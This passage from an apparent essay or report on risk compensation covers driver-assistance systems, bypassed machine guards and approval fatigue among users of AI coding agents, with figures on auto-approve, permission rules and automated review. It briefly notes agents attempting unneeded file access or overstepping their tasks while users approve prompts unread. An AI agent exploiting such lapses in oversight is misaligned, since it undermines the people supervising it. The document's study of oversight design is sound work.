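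Participants still let the assistant share too much data. When they mistook unnecessary data for necessary, they allowed the assistant to share it 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they allowed it 38% of the time. People who used AI more were more willing to share. Participants were better at recognising which data were sensitive. They often refused to share their Social Security number even when the task required it, but almost always shared details of meetings. In terms of the threshold formula, they seem to have judged the harm a leak would do better than the chance that a request was unjustified.

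Wu and colleagues asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them with every request, so people may be less careful in real use. On the other hand, participants had no real data at stake and no task they needed to finish. They also never saw the consequences of a wrong decision, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after an agent does damage.

### When experience corrects confidence

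People can learn how far to trust a tool, or themselves, when mistakes are frequent, come to light quickly and have an obvious cause. Programming with an agent often meets these conditions. In a later study, Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and a failed test can reveal an error within minutes. Programmers can also compare and review the results before releasing them. An experienced programmer's opinion of how well an agent writes ordinary code is therefore probably well founded. But in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

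Users learn little about rare disasters from the same experience. If each session carries a risk r of a disaster, the chance of getting through n sessions without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. At a risk of 1 in 250, one user in 20 would still have a clean record after 750 sessions, although someone who ran five sessions a day would have a disaster about every 50 days on average. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, that user would need about 30,000 sessions without a disaster, which would take about 16 years.

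A clean record can mislead. If almost everyone has one, it is a reason to feel slightly better than average, but not to choose a weaker setting. Dividing the accident rates in Benoît and Dubra's example by 100 gives 0.8%, 0.4% and zero. After one period, 99.6% of drivers have a clean record, and each of them can correctly conclude that they are probably a little safer than average. But their expected chance of an accident falls only from 0.4% to 0.399%.

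Some harm also goes unnoticed. In the Montreal study, the monthly examinations turned up 18 malicious or unwanted programs that the antivirus software had missed. Participants had reported only one of them, a fake antivirus program that kept opening windows and prompting for payment. Most of the others were adware or similar programs that the owners had unknowingly installed. People who write password-stealing software have even more reason to keep it hidden, so victims may never connect a later theft with the setting that let the software in.

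Turning protection off can worsen people's judgment of risk because it removes warnings, which are a form of feedback. A driver who hears the collision warning three times in a week has some evidence of following too closely, even without a crash. With the warning off, the same week would seem uneventful. Approval prompts can likewise show users who read them that an agent keeps trying to access files it does not need.

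A company can learn about harms too rare for any one user to learn from. If a setting leads to disaster in one session in 10,000, a company that can detect the disasters will find about 100 in a million sessions. It could display the rate next to the setting, which would help people who underrate the danger. People who overrate their own skill might still think the rate applied only to others.

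## Whether protection leads people to take more risk

A driver with the collision warning on may trust the chime to sound in time, follow the car ahead more closely, and so lose some of the protection. By the same reasoning, a driver who switches the warning off might compensate by keeping a longer distance.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument that protection leads people to take more risk. In the 1960s American regulators began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. According to a research review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Peltzman found that the rules had not lowered the highway death rate but had shifted some of the deaths from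 drivers to pedestrians. In Peltzman's theory, drivers want safety but also speed and thrills. Equipment that makes crashes less deadly makes speeding less dangerous, so the theory predicts that drivers will go faster, but not by how much.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in his theory of risk homeostasis that people compare the risk they feel with a target level and adjust their behaviour until the two match. If he is right, better equipment cannot reduce accidents for long unless something else, such as a reward for accident-free driving, lowers the target. Supporters often cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, presumably because drivers were nervous, and returned to their old level within about a year.

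Wilde's claim is hard to reconcile with how much the risk of driving varies. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, notes that the American death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. On some rural main roads it was more than nine times as high as on urban motorways. Drivers may have felt equally safe despite these differences, but if so, the theory no longer predicts accidents.

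Peltzman's weaker claim has fared better than his estimate. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the benefits of the equipment far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Garbacz's later studies of seat-belt use in New Zealand and the United States did find signs of it, so the answer depends heavily on the data and the model. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most tests have used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers who got the equipment were the ones who took more risks.

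### Measuring the offset

Let e be the proportion by which a protection would reduce risk if nobody changed their behaviour, and a the reduction that actually occurs. The share of the expected benefit that is lost is

offset = 1 − a/e

An offset of 0 means people take no extra risk in response to the protection, and an offset of 1 means the extra risk they take cancels its benefit. An offset above 1 means the protection does more harm than good, and a negative offset means people become more careful.

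Suppose a warning would cut a driver's crash risk by 40%, from 100 to 60, but the driver relaxes and this raises the risk by a sixth, to 70. The warning has then reduced the risk by 30% instead of 40%, so the offset is 0.25.

Riskier behaviour can cancel a small improvement in safety much more easily than a large one. If a protection removes a fraction e of the risk, behaviour has to multiply the remaining risk by 1/(1 − e) to cancel the benefit completely. For a protection that removes 10% of the risk, that is an increase of about 11%, which might take only a slightly higher speed. For one that removes 40%, it is an increase of about 67%.

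If the offset is close to 1, a weaker setting adds little harm because the people who choose it take more care, and requiring a minimum setting achieves almost nothing. If the offset is close to 0, a weaker setting increases harm by the full amount that the stronger setting would have prevented. The theory can therefore support user choice or limits on it, depending on the size of the offset, which has to be measured.

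Even with a large offset, switching protection off can still be harmful if people keep the habits they formed while it was on. If the driver in the example forgets that the warning is off and stays relaxed, the risk rises to 117, which is higher than if the car had never had a warning.

The offset also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A driver who goes faster because they're wearing a seat belt gets a shorter trip, while pedestrians face more danger and get nothing in return.

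### Taxis with antilock brakes

The best-known test concerns antilock brakes (ABS), which let a driver steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels from locking. They did very well on test tracks, and a German engineer predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested Wilde's theory in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs that were identical except that some had ABS, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. Over three years, the cabs with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that drivers with ABS also went faster, took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the ABS cabs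 had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

At face value, the offset was about 1, but it may have been lower. Evans notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, so total harm probably fell. The study may also have been too small, since reliably detecting a 12.5% fall in accidents would have required almost 900 accidents in each group, a lot for one taxi company.

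In Norway, Sagberg and others (1997) filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without it. At 80 km/h that is about 13 metres closer. Speeds did not differ, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own. The study did not assign ABS at random, so the drivers who had it may already have differed from the others. But a test-track study described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* also suggests that drivers take more risk with ABS. After practising with it on wet surfaces, drivers chose slightly higher speeds, and their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with standard brakes.

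A smaller safety benefit than expected does not prove that people took more risks. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared seven 1992 General Motors models with ABS to their 1991 versions without it. On wet roads, the cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead, but other cars were 30% more likely to run into them. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver is no less careful than before. The offset formula would count those extra collisions as compensation.

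### Seat belts and racing cars

Seat belt laws offer a different test, since a belt reduces injuries but doesn't prevent crashes. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Vrolix lists many other studies with the same pattern, which is what Peltzman's theory predicts. But Harvey and Durbin left open whether something else had caused the increases.

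Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) had data on how many people in each American state wore seat belts, as well as when each state's law took effect. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. The benefit was smaller than the government had assumed, but selective recruitment, in which the people who start wearing belts are those already less likely to crash, could explain part of the gap.

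Experiments on the road also disagree. In the Netherlands, Janssen had drivers who didn't normally wear seat belts wear them on a 105 km motorway route, and they drove faster. Evans cites other field studies that found no such change and puts the offset for compulsory belts between −0.2 and 0.1. He argues that death in a crash is too remote a possibility to influence everyday driving, and that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to slow people down.

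That explanation should not hold for people who face death regularly, and apparently it does not. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimates that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, an offset of about 1. The estimated response was stronger when the study considered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver. Unlike most commuters, racing drivers had good reason to think about that chance and could win by going slightly faster.

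### When people compensate

Evans collected two dozen comparisons of expected and actual safety changes. The outcomes range from more safety than expected to outright harm. The table combines some of these comparisons with the results for taxis and racing drivers.

| Change | What happened | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing beams inside car doors | few drivers know they are there | about 0 |
| Compulsory seat belts | deaths fell about as much as expected | −0.2 to 0.1 |
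| Faster acceleration | drivers crossing a road used up 0.37 of the 0.50 seconds gained | 0.74 |
| ABS in Munich taxis | no fall in the number of accidents | about 1 |
| Safer Formula One cars | no fall in driver casualties | about 1 |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | about twice as many pedestrians hit, relative to use | above 1 |

The acceleration figure measures a safety margin, not crashes. The crossings result comes from comparing 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings over five years. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

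James Hedlund, a traffic safety researcher, tried to explain such differences in a lecture in 2000. Hedlund reviewed the arguments for and against risk compensation and named four conditions that make it likely:

- People notice the protection.
- It affects them, for example by making a task easier or making them feel safer.
- They have a motive to behave differently.
- They are free to do so.

Door beams do not meet the first condition. Antilock brakes meet all four for a taxi driver, who can feel the brakes working, earns more by driving faster and has no supervisor in the car. A speed limiter like the one in the British ISA trials makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because a driver who feels safer must override the limiter to go faster. Drivers notice collision and lane warnings but get little that they want from them, which may be why the General Motors study found no substantial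 adverse adaptation.

Face masks also meet the conditions, and people seem to have compensated for them by taking more risk during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data from before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. People under the orders spent 11–24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether this behavior and the masks together raised or lowered infections. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* finds that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was at best partial.

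### Cruise control and partial automation

Adaptive cruise control, a newer form of driver assistance, keeps a speed that the driver selects and slows down for the car ahead. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022), 40 drivers in the Boston area used cars with this feature for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 95% with adaptive cruise control on and 77% without it.

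*Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2021) estimates that the extra speed of drivers using the system alone raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate leaves out benefits such as longer following distances and earlier braking, so the system could still improve safety overall. The extra speeding may also have little to do with feeling safe. Both test cars let drivers change the selected speed in steps of 5 mph, which makes it easy to overshoot the limit. People may also turn on cruise control mainly when the road is clear and they want to go fast anyway.

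The evidence on attention is more worrying. Partial automation adds steering to cruise control, but the driver must keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. According to the corrected figures, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

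A larger study found the same problem, though it did not always develop gradually. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all. Each group paid less attention to the road with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group, recruited because its members drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. Volvo had updated the software between groups, but the researchers could not say whether the updates made a difference.

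Drivers can also adapt to the safeguard itself. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. The car reminded them to turn the wheel slightly if it did not detect their hands, and the warnings grew more insistent if they did not respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that first reminders became 26% more frequent between the first and fourth weeks, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could look away and when to nudge the wheel. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that the drivers were paying more attention.

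The drivers behaved as Peltzman's theory suggests. Partial automation made inattention feel less risky, so they more often ate or looked at their phones. This is not compensation for added safety in the strict sense, because partial automation is mainly a convenience.

Design may limit how much extra risk people take. Some systems let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But what people say they would do is weaker evidence than video of them driving.

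### Antivirus software and AI agents

There is much less evidence about computers. Someone with antivirus software might open attachments they would otherwise delete. The Montreal laptop study cannot test this, because all its participants had the software. Comparing people who chose antivirus software with people who did not would have the same self-selection problem as the Oslo taxi comparison.

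The closest evidence for AI is an experiment by Neil Perry and others at Stanford, published in 2023. Participants who had an AI assistant for programming tasks wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This shows that help from AI can make people more confident without making their work safer. However, the assistant was a tool for writing code, not a safety check. It was also a 2022 model, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of code from current systems.

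Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often. They may be taking more care because they have less protection, watching more closely to make up for the missing prompts, but Anthropic's data is not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

Automated review seems likely to meet Hedlund's conditions. Users notice that the prompts have stopped, they save time, and they can give the agent larger tasks or access to more files. By Anthropic's rough figure, the review stops 83% of dangerous actions. Users would have to let the agent attempt nearly six times as many dangerous actions to cancel the benefit over having no check at all. But if a user reading prompts would have stopped half of those actions, a threefold increase is enough. Someone who used to supervise one small change at a time and now leaves several agents running overnight could easily exceed that.

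A company could test whether protection leads people to take more risk by giving automated review to a random half of the users who now approve actions manually. It would then compare what the two groups let their agents access, how closely they check the results and how much damage occurs. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 also allows a before-and-after comparison, but this is less reliable because models and tasks change at the same time.

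### Which settings are most exposed

When protection stays in the background until an emergency, people probably offset little of its benefit by taking more risk. IIHS (2024) compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan Rogues and found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither. Buyers of the better-equipped cars may have been more careful people, but the 49% figure already includes the effect of any extra risk they took because of the equipment, and that effect did not come close to cancelling the benefit.

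The same research found no convincing extra benefit from partial automation. Rogues that had it crashed even less often, but the reduction was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation, as on fast ones. Better headlights may explain part of the reduction. Distraction could be one reason the automation itself did not help, although the crash records do not show whether it was switched on.

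For warnings and emergency braking, it seems reasonable to guess that riskier driving offsets between zero and about a quarter of the safety benefit. For equipment that drivers can feel and use to go faster, such as better brakes, half or more of the benefit may disappear. Neither range can safely be applied to AI agents, because nobody has a comparable record of losses for them.

A driver who turns off a collision warning is therefore unlikely to compensate by driving more carefully, and so loses most of the warning's safety benefit. Users are most likely to respond to protection by taking more risk when a feature relieves them of work all the time, as cruise control, partial automation and automated review do. Makers of these features have to monitor what people do with the attention they save, because a stricter detector may encourage them to look away for longer.

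## Workload, deadlines and approval fatigue

People can choose too weak a setting even when they judge the danger correctly and care about others. Anna, the imaginary driver, might do so under a deadline. If many weak settings arise this way, showing users accident statistics will not change them, and makers will be wrong to treat them as considered choices. Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where someone other than the user often sets the deadline.

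### A limited supply of care

The best-known account of how people run out of patience with safety rules comes from computer security. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits to themselves and the company. Each demand used up some of their limited willingness to comply, and once it was gone, they stopped complying. Beautement and colleagues advise companies to reserve this willingness for the rules that matter most.

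Herley judged each piece of security advice alone, by whether it saves more time than it takes. Under the compliance budget model, people can skip a worthwhile precaution because earlier demands have used up their willingness to comply. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this idea, the burden builds up across tasks, and perceived effort matters more than measurable effort. A prompt that takes two seconds to answer can feel burdensome if it interrupts a train of thought.

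A rough calculation shows how limited time for reading prompts affects the choice of threshold. The hypothetical detector from the beginning checks the 200 actions, nearly all harmless, that an AI agent attempts in a day. The user will spend ten minutes a day on prompts and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, so they read 40 and approve the rest unread. The calculation also assumes that those 40 are a random selection and that the user recognises every danger they read about.

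| Threshold | Prompts per day | Share the user reads | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 100 | 40% | 39% |
| 1 | 32 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 (lax) | about 5 | 100% | 50% |

The strict setting stops the fewest dangerous actions, although its detector misses almost none. If a new password rule takes up half of the ten minutes, the user can read only 20 prompts, and the middle setting stops 53% of dangerous actions instead of 84%. The people who wrote the rule would probably never learn that it had this effect.

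Seventeen interviews cannot show how large such a budget is, and nobody can measure it directly. Employees' willingness to comply may also grow, for example after a colleague loses a week's work. But the conflict between security and work seems to be common. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees who had reasons for not following security policies, also found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. Researchers at University College London point out in *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) that employers tend to assume staff have time for security, when staff must take that time from their paid work.

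Some employees stay within the rules by avoiding situations where the rules apply. The slides mention people who do not answer email from home, do not take a company laptop or do not work with outsiders. A security department that counted only violations would not notice the work the company was losing.

### How work drifts towards danger

The compliance budget concerns individuals, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain how a whole organisation can end up working dangerously although nobody decided that it should. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, a workload greater than staff will accept, and unsafe operation. Within these boundaries, people try different ways of doing a job and notice which take less effort, while managers push them towards those that cost less. Both pressures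 move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

Staff usually notice when they are overworked or over budget, but they may not notice that they are close to an accident. Hazardous systems have several safeguards, so ignoring one of them often has no visible effect. Suppose an AI agent attempts one harmful action a month, and approval prompts and automatic tests each independently stop nine in ten. With both in place, a harmful action gets through about once every eight years. If the programmers stop reading the prompts, one gets through about every ten months, so they may work for most of a year without any sign that something has changed. If another team then relaxes the tests because it believes someone is reading the prompts, almost every harmful action gets through.

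One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The design of the ship and the harbour, excess loads and passengers, time pressure and the crew's routines all contributed. The people responsible worked in different departments and organisations. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

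Rasmussen also doubts that breaking a rule is a good sign of carelessness, because hardly anyone follows work instructions to the letter. Civil servants who want to strike without stopping work do so by following every rule. Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns can counter the drift only while they continue, and would rather make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them.

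Rasmussen's account rests largely on disasters. Accident reports leave out companies that faced the same pressure and stayed safe, so he cannot say how often or how fast work drifts toward unsafe practice. Estimating that requires figures from ordinary workplaces.

### Bypassed machine guards

Factory machines have covers, fences and doors that keep people away from moving parts. Many doors have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. Workers can defeat the switch, for instance by plugging in a spare part that makes the door appear closed. This reduces protection below the floor, the minimum that the law and the manufacturer meant to be fixed.

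*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), written for Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports two surveys on how often workers bypass machine guards and why. The first collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers in metalworking firms had bypassed 37% of guards, either permanently or for certain tasks. The company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. These are informed guesses, since nobody counted the guards.

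Respondents also gave reasons in their own words. Saving time accounted for 22% of the answers, time or performance pressure for 14%, and higher output for 7%, so 43% concerned speed. Convenience was also a common answer. Respondents mentioned saving time about twice as often as ignorance or disregard of the danger.

These were mostly the opinions of people whose job is to prevent bypassing. For the second survey, inspectors examined 202 bypassed machines during routine visits and, where possible, questioned the operators.

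- Among the operators, 83% saw a benefit to the firm in the bypass.
- The firm tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases.
- In 14% of cases, operators said that others expected it of them. Some of this pressure came from colleagues, and Apfeld and colleagues estimate that the firm itself actively expected a bypass in about 7% of cases.

Firms thus rarely had to demand a bypass, because they could overlook it. Some had also bought machines that left operators little choice. Of 100 machines on which operators had bypassed guards for automatic running, 60 had no safe way of doing the manual work that the job required. The other 40 had one, but operators still bypassed the guards, often because the guards blocked the view or slowed the work. A stricter switch would not help on the 60 machines unless the manufacturer also added a safe way to do the manual work.

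Besides workload, operators' low estimate of the danger contributed to the bypassing. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger from the bypass at 2.5 on average, compared with 4.2 among inspectors and safety specialists. Apfeld and colleagues think operators came to see the bypass as harmless because nothing had happened so far. If so, pressure and overconfidence are hard to separate. Someone may bypass a guard to meet a deadline, then keep it bypassed because the machine now seems safe without it.

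In the survey, operators who had bypassed a guard for a particular kind of task left it bypassed for automatic running in 69% of cases, although 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. Bypasses that were needed for only minutes stayed in place much longer, so a person's current setting does not show that they still want it.

Inspectors could record only what they noticed or what staff showed them, so the 202 machines are not a random sample. Firms that hide their bypasses are probably under-represented, and they may put more or less pressure on operators than other firms do.

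A later survey suggests that managers matter a great deal. For *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024), DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, again mostly safety specialists. Just over half knew of a bypass that a manager had also known about. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed guards on 27% of machines, including 10% permanently. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 37%, which was the share of guards rather than machines and covered only metalworking.

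| | Managers had tolerated a bypass | Managers had not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed guards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Firms where a bypass had caused an accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV attributes the difference to the managers' behaviour. This is plausible, but managers in firms with many bypassed machines also have more chances to discover one. Small firms had both more bypassing and more tolerance of it, which could explain part of the difference. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French occupational-risk organisation, gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed guards in Germany, some of them fatal.

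### What an approval rate can show

Bypassing a machine guard took 12 minutes on average, but a user can grant an AI agent's request for approval in about a second without reading it. The agent may ask again a minute later. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of such requests.

Many users had also arranged to get fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow a program such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. If both are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had more or less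 switched off the prompts for shell commands. 62% of users had at some point used auto-approve or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Figures for Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, are similar. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, looked at one week of interactive command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about one action in 220. They started 13.4% of sessions with every tool trusted, Kiro's form of auto-approve, compared with a quarter of sessions for Claude Code. One user complained of being "really tired of approving every single request", and Giri and Raina write that many people turned the prompts off after seeing enough of them. The percentages alone do not show that the fatigue came first, because some of these users may have preferred auto-approve from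 the start.

It is tempting to conclude from a 97% approval rate that users do not read the prompts. But if 97% of prompts concern harmless actions, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Leaving aside refusals of harmless actions,

share refused = share that deserve refusal × share of those that the user catches

and very different users can produce the same result.

| Prompts that deserve refusal | Share of those the user catches | Approval rate |
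|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. An earlier figure for Claude Code was 93%, so the share of refusals has more than halved since then. Users may have grown tired, or the agent may have become better at proposing sensible actions.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual actions. Users therefore think about a question when it seems worth their attention, rather than approving everything out of blind trust in the agent or because they cannot be bothered to disagree.

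The contrast is still not proof. A user may reject a plan that is safe but not what they wanted, which happens less often with a command that carries out an agreed plan. Plans also come up less often and are easier to understand than a line of code. A better test would show people the same dangerous request at different points in their work. In an Anthropic experiment of this kind, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered. We would expect this if fatigue, rather than a settled preference, explained many of the approvals.

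### Why programmers approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how people make these decisions. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
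| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Sometimes cuts short or skips reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Is more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

One interview participant described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". They would test the result and release it if it worked. Another was often in too much of a rush to think much about requests before approving them. A third found that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and sometimes turned the prompts off.

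Participants also took less care for reasons other than pressure. Some paid less attention because the agent worked in a closed environment where it could do little damage, and others because it had performed reliably several times. Over three quarters of the survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. About a fifth refused to give blanket permission at all. Work makes people hurry, but for nearly a third of respondents it was also a reason to be more careful, presumably because mistakes there matter more.

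Salerno and colleagues conclude that toolmakers should not treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically. But researchers are building permission systems that learn from past decisions. Wu and colleagues asked Americans what data an imaginary assistant could share, and developed a way to predict people's future choices partly from their earlier ones. Suppose a programmer would refuse one request in ten with time to think, but refuses only one in fifty during a busy month. A system that learns from that month will approve too much afterwards, and will have little chance to correct the mistake because the user never sees the requests it approves.

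People can choose one thing in advance and do another when they have to decide. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set standing rules beforehand, they set most of them to "ask". Yet in most cases where the agent overstepped its task, a human had explicitly approved the action when asked. The participants seem to have wanted a say in the decisions but not used it well. A maker could therefore think they wanted strict protection or almost none, depending on whether it looked only at their rules or only at their approvals.

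The interviews and survey rely on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful, since few people like to admit it. Participants were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and may have had unusually strong views on permissions. The 42.1% figure combines time, fatigue and information overload, so it does not show how much deadlines contribute. Measuring that would require following the same people through busy and quiet weeks.

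### Who gains from speed and who answers for damage

An employee and an employer may want different settings even if they agree about the risk. Suppose that turning off approval prompts brings a total gain G and an expected damage D. The weaker setting is worthwhile overall if G is greater than D. An employee who receives a share g of the gain and bears a share d of the damage will prefer it if

g × G > d × D

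Someone may get half of the gain from a weaker setting, by going home earlier or impressing the boss, but bear only a twentieth of the damage. That person will prefer the weaker setting as long as the damage is less than ten times the gain. Incentives can also encourage too much caution. A programmer who would be fired for a single leak but isn't rewarded for speed has reason to study approval prompts that are not worth the time.

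When a machine guard is removed, the firm gets much of the extra output and the operator is the one who gets hurt, so workers seem to need protection from their employers. With an AI agent, the company suffers if there is a leak, which was the argument for letting employers set the limits. But in both cases the employer usually sets the deadline. A manager who demands a result in three hours and also requires staff to read every approval prompt gets the work on time and has someone to blame if it goes wrong. Rasmussen notes that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that this person is likely to be punished.

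Some employers have chosen a setting for everyone. Garner Health made automated review the default for all 550 employees. The software company Gusto adopted automated review because, according to Anthropic, fatigue from prompts was pushing its engineers towards auto-approve. The reviewing model has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the review is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but does not report how many blocks were false alarms.

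Automated review can reduce how much attention users need to give to approvals. During a week of internal use at Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of Kiro's actions. A model reviewed the rest and passed about 2% of those on to the user, or roughly 0.6% of all actions. A person can read that few prompts carefully, but how much safer they are depends on whether the model passes on the right ones.

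Employers also have a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Anthropic says that among its business customers, users of automated review ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging into a project). If prompts alone accounted for that difference, a company that insisted on them would lose a lot of output.

However, self-selection may explain part of the difference. Anthropic does not say whom it compared or over what period. Automated review was optional, and the customers who chose it may already have been the most productive, or had the kind of work that agents do well. If they would have shipped 15% more anyway, automated review raised their output by only about 9% (1.25 / 1.15 = 1.087). Comparing the same people before and after they adopted it would remove this problem but add another, because the underlying models improved at the same time. The effect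 also depends on which setting people used before, since automated review saves many interruptions for those who had approved actions manually but none for those who had used auto-approve.

Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of what the employer gains. One large change can count for less than three small ones, and the figure does not subtract the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra work or repairing mistakes. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster than those written by humans alone and received fewer comments and reviews. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less checking later, which is the kind of combined weakening that Rasmussen describes.

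An employer could get a better estimate from a randomised trial that counted both finished work and damage. If the employer only bans auto-approve and leaves the deadlines unchanged, employees who used to skip the prompts will probably approve them unread. They will be no better protected, and the company's records will list every action as authorised by a human.

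## How defaults and interface design shape the setting

Defenders of user choice treat a setting as evidence of what the user wants, but that evidence is weak if a different screen design would have led the same person to a different setting. Makers decide what the default is, how easy the control is to find and how irritating the protection is. These decisions all affect how much protection people end up with, though not equally in every product.

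### A sign-up screen with one option already selected

Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, tested a content filter on an imitation social network called WeConnect. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, for which 3,500 British adults signed up through an online panel in late 2023. On one sign-up screen, they were asked to choose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then scrolled through 24 posts, of which 12 contained hate, violence or misinformation under the first setting and 2 under the second. At the end, participants could keep or change their setting with one click.

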